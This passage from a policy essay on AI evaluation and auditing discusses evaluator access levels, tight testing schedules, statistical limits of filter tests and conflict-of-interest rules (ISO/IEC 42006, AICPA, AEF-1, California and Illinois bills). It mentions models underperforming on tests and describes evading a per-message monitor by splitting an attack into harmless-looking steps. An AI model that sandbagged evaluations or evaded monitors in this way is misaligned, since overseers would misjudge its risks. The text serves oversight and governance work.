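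AAL-4 is about deception by the company, but a model could also mislead an honest company and its auditor. AISI noted early on that someone might manipulate a system so that it failed certain tests and appeared less capable than it was. A model might also underperform on tests without anyone intending it. Even complete company records might not reveal this, because the staff might not know about it.

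The paper also recommends that each finding state the conditions under which it holds, and lapse when those conditions change. An audit of a model can become misleading within days if the developer updates the model. ISO certificates usually run for three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year in between. That is reasonable for a procedure that changes slowly, but a test result should expire much sooner, or the model should be retested after each major update.

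### How shallow access misleads an honest assessor

An evaluator's access depends on what it can do with the model, what the developer tells it and how much time it has. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) combines the first two into three access levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
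|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box: examine the model's internal activity fully and train it further | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

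The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't specify what that means. Charnock and colleagues think their three levels of access match the three standards the code mentions: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. They found the evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, similarly unspecific, since it requires "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever the evaluator is testing.

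These access levels are easy to confuse with the AALs. An evaluator with AL3 access to one model could learn almost nothing about how the company uses its other models, so the audit might give little assurance about the company as a whole.

Time is often the tightest limit on an evaluation. Apollo Research and Britain's AI institute (AISI) had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Under the testing plan in an early AISI paper, automated tests alone took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. More thorough testing, including some manual attacks by experts, took another week or two, and the deepest assessments took several weeks. An evaluator with less than a week would probably complete the automated tests and little else. AISI rated those tests low on accuracy and had little confidence that they revealed the most a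 model could do.

This can mislead an assessor with no conflict of interest. In an invented example, a model can guide a beginner through a dangerous laboratory procedure, but the developer has added a filter that blocks most questions about the procedure. The assessor has four days and AL1 access to the finished product. It sends 300 dangerous requests, and the filter blocks them all.

An assessor who sees a filter block 300 harmful requests in a row can't confidently rule out a failure rate of nearly 1%. A filter that let through 1% of such requests would still have about a 5% chance of blocking all 300. At that rate, a criminal who kept trying would succeed after about 100 attempts on average, or sooner with a cleverly disguised request.

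More seriously, the assessor has tested the filter and learned very little about the model behind it. The dangerous ability will be available if the developer switches the filter off for trusted customers or if someone steals the model. An assessor with a version trained not to refuse requests might have found that ability within hours. Charnock and colleagues call this kind of missed danger a false negative.

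Developers don't always need to grant AL3 access to prevent such mistakes. They can let an evaluator query a version without refusals or filters, and read the model's reasoning, while keeping its internal workings secret. But the researchers also found that access to a model's internal activity makes attacks on it more effective, so evaluators without that access may miss some weaknesses.

Shallow access can also lead an evaluator to overstate a danger. An evaluator that sees one alarming answer may not have time to repeat the test, or may not know about a safeguard that would stop the attack in practice.

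Developers have reason to be cautious. An outsider who sees the probabilities of possible next words may be able to work out a model's size, and one who can train the model further could make it more dangerous. Supervising visitors also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and a staff member who coordinates the evaluation could probably reduce these problems, as they do in other industries. They are less optimistic about some privacy tools, which are not yet efficient enough for developers to rely on for large computations.

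Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier must ask before the audit whether the client plans to withhold anything, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier can't do an adequate audit without it, the audit can't go ahead until the client grants suitable access. A model evaluator could apply the same rule to individual conclusions. In the example above, the evaluator would tell the developer in advance that, without an unfiltered version of the model, it could report on the filter but not on the model's capabilities.

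### An evaluator that helps build the safeguard

In another invented case, the evaluator gets better access because it helps the developer. In January 2029 Pellow, an evaluation firm with 12 employees, tests a large developer's new model. It finds that the model helps with a cyberattack in 60 of 500 attempts (12%) when the attacker splits the request into harmless-looking steps. The developer's monitor misses these attacks because it checks each message separately. Pellow suggests a monitor that reads the whole conversation.

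From February to April, two of Pellow's engineers help build this monitor and choose the risk score at which it blocks a user. In September, Pellow repeats its test. The model now helps in five of 500 attempts, or 1%, and Pellow reports that the safeguard works.

The engineers knew Pellow's attacks when they built the monitor, so it may stop those attacks and miss others, even if the numbers are correct. Pellow also has little reason to look for a new attack that would show its own design had failed.

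ISO/IEC 42006 applies only if Pellow certifies AI management systems. If the developer is its certification client, Pellow could report that the monitor misses attacks spread over several messages, but it couldn't recommend a specific replacement or help build it. The rules are less clear if the developer doesn't apply for certification until September. Building a monitor may not count as management-system consultancy, and Pellow would then have to judge for itself whether the conflict was acceptable. But writing the procedure for handling the monitor's alerts would count as consultancy, which is forbidden.

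The accountancy codes apply if Pellow is an accountancy firm that gives a formal opinion on the monitor. Under the AICPA's code, Pellow could test the model and suggest a fix, provided the developer decided whether to adopt it. Choosing the blocking score is a management decision, so Pellow's engineers shouldn't have made it. If the developer's staff had chosen the score, Pellow would still have to judge whether keeping the two engineers off the reassessment reduced the self-review threat enough. A reasonable outsider might doubt that it did, because reviewers in a firm of 12 would know whose work they were checking.

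AEF-1 would probably allow all four steps, since the developer doesn't control Pellow. Pellow would have to disclose its work on the monitor as a relevant conflict of interest. However, the checklist's question about simultaneous employment might not reveal that work, because the engineers finished in April.

Whether California's AB 1405 applies depends on what the September assessment is for. A plain test of the model probably isn't a covered audit. But if the developer's published safety framework promises a monitor of this kind, and the developer hires Pellow to check that it follows the framework, Pellow couldn't evaluate the monitor, no matter how long it waited, because Pellow materially designed it. If Pellow had only made January's suggestion, it could probably still evaluate the monitor, though a very detailed suggestion that the developer copied might count as design. It is also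 unclear whether Pellow could audit the rest of the framework and leave the monitor to someone else.

Illinois's SB 315 would matter if the developer hired Pellow for its compulsory annual audit. Like the consultancy that audits a risk framework it wrote, Pellow could probably do the audit. Its report might not mention the two engineers' work if they took no part in the audit.

| Rules | Test and suggest a fix | Help build the monitor | Assess the monitor later |
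|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006, for a certification client | Test not clearly forbidden; specific fix forbidden | Forbidden | Unclear if the developer became a client after the work |
| AICPA code | Allowed if the client decides | Possible, but not choosing the blocking score | Possible if the remaining threat is acceptable |
| AEF-1 | Allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed with disclosure |
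| California AB 1405 | Probably allowed | Allowed | Forbidden in a covered audit; a plain model test is probably outside the law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Allowed | No specific rule | Probably allowed |

California's rule deals with the conflict most directly. It would let Pellow share what it learned in January but would stop it from auditing its own design in September. The conflict is just as serious in a plain model test, which California's law probably doesn't cover. An evaluators' standard could fill this gap by forbidding evaluators to judge whether a safeguard they materially designed is adequate.

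### Separation without losing the experts

A narrow rule of this kind would exclude far fewer experts than the certifiers' ban. Suppose eight firms can test models for biological risks, and each of six developers has had help from two of them with its safeguards. All eight firms could easily have worked on at least one of these 12 projects. A rule that excluded any firm that had advised any developer would then leave no eligible firm. If the rule excluded only the firms that had built the safeguard under assessment, each developer could still choose from six.

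Evaluators could also separate their advisers from their assessors. A large firm can give the two teams different managers and keep the assessment team's new attacks secret from the builders. Pellow, with 12 employees, would find this much harder, and its income would still depend on both kinds of work. Separate teams therefore make more sense when a firm gave only minor advice than when it largely designed the safeguard.

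Rotating evaluators reduces familiarity, and a new team may try attacks the old one never considered. But a new evaluator with only a week might spend most of it learning how to run the tests. The old evaluator could save time by passing on its methods and results, with a contract protecting the developer's secrets. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies may accidentally carry technical knowledge from one to another. Frequent rotation would increase that risk.

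In Pellow's case, the best solution would be for a second firm to assess the safeguards. Pellow could repeat its January attacks so that the two results are comparable. The second firm would then attack the monitor in ways that Pellow hadn't tried and judge whether it was good enough. The developer would pay for extra work only on the safeguards that its evaluator had helped to build. It would also have to give the second firm access to sensitive systems, which it may resist. The second firm would need enough time and information to do more than repeat Pellow's test.

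Model evaluators could also subcontract or form consortia, as *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests, but ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't allow a certifier to outsource its ISO/IEC 42001 certification work to another organisation. The certifier can contract an individual specialist as a technical expert, who may advise the audit team but may not act as an auditor. Such an expert could explain a developer's biology tests, but the auditors would still have to reach their own conclusions.

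All of these options would work better if evaluators published the scope and limits of each assessment. In its September report, Pellow should name the model version it tested and state how long it had, what access it had and whether the developer refused any requests. It should disclose that two of its engineers helped build the monitor and that it tried only the attacks it had used in January. It should also state that the result lapses if the developer changes the model or the monitor. Readers could then see that the drop from 12% to 1% applied only to attacks the builders already knew about.
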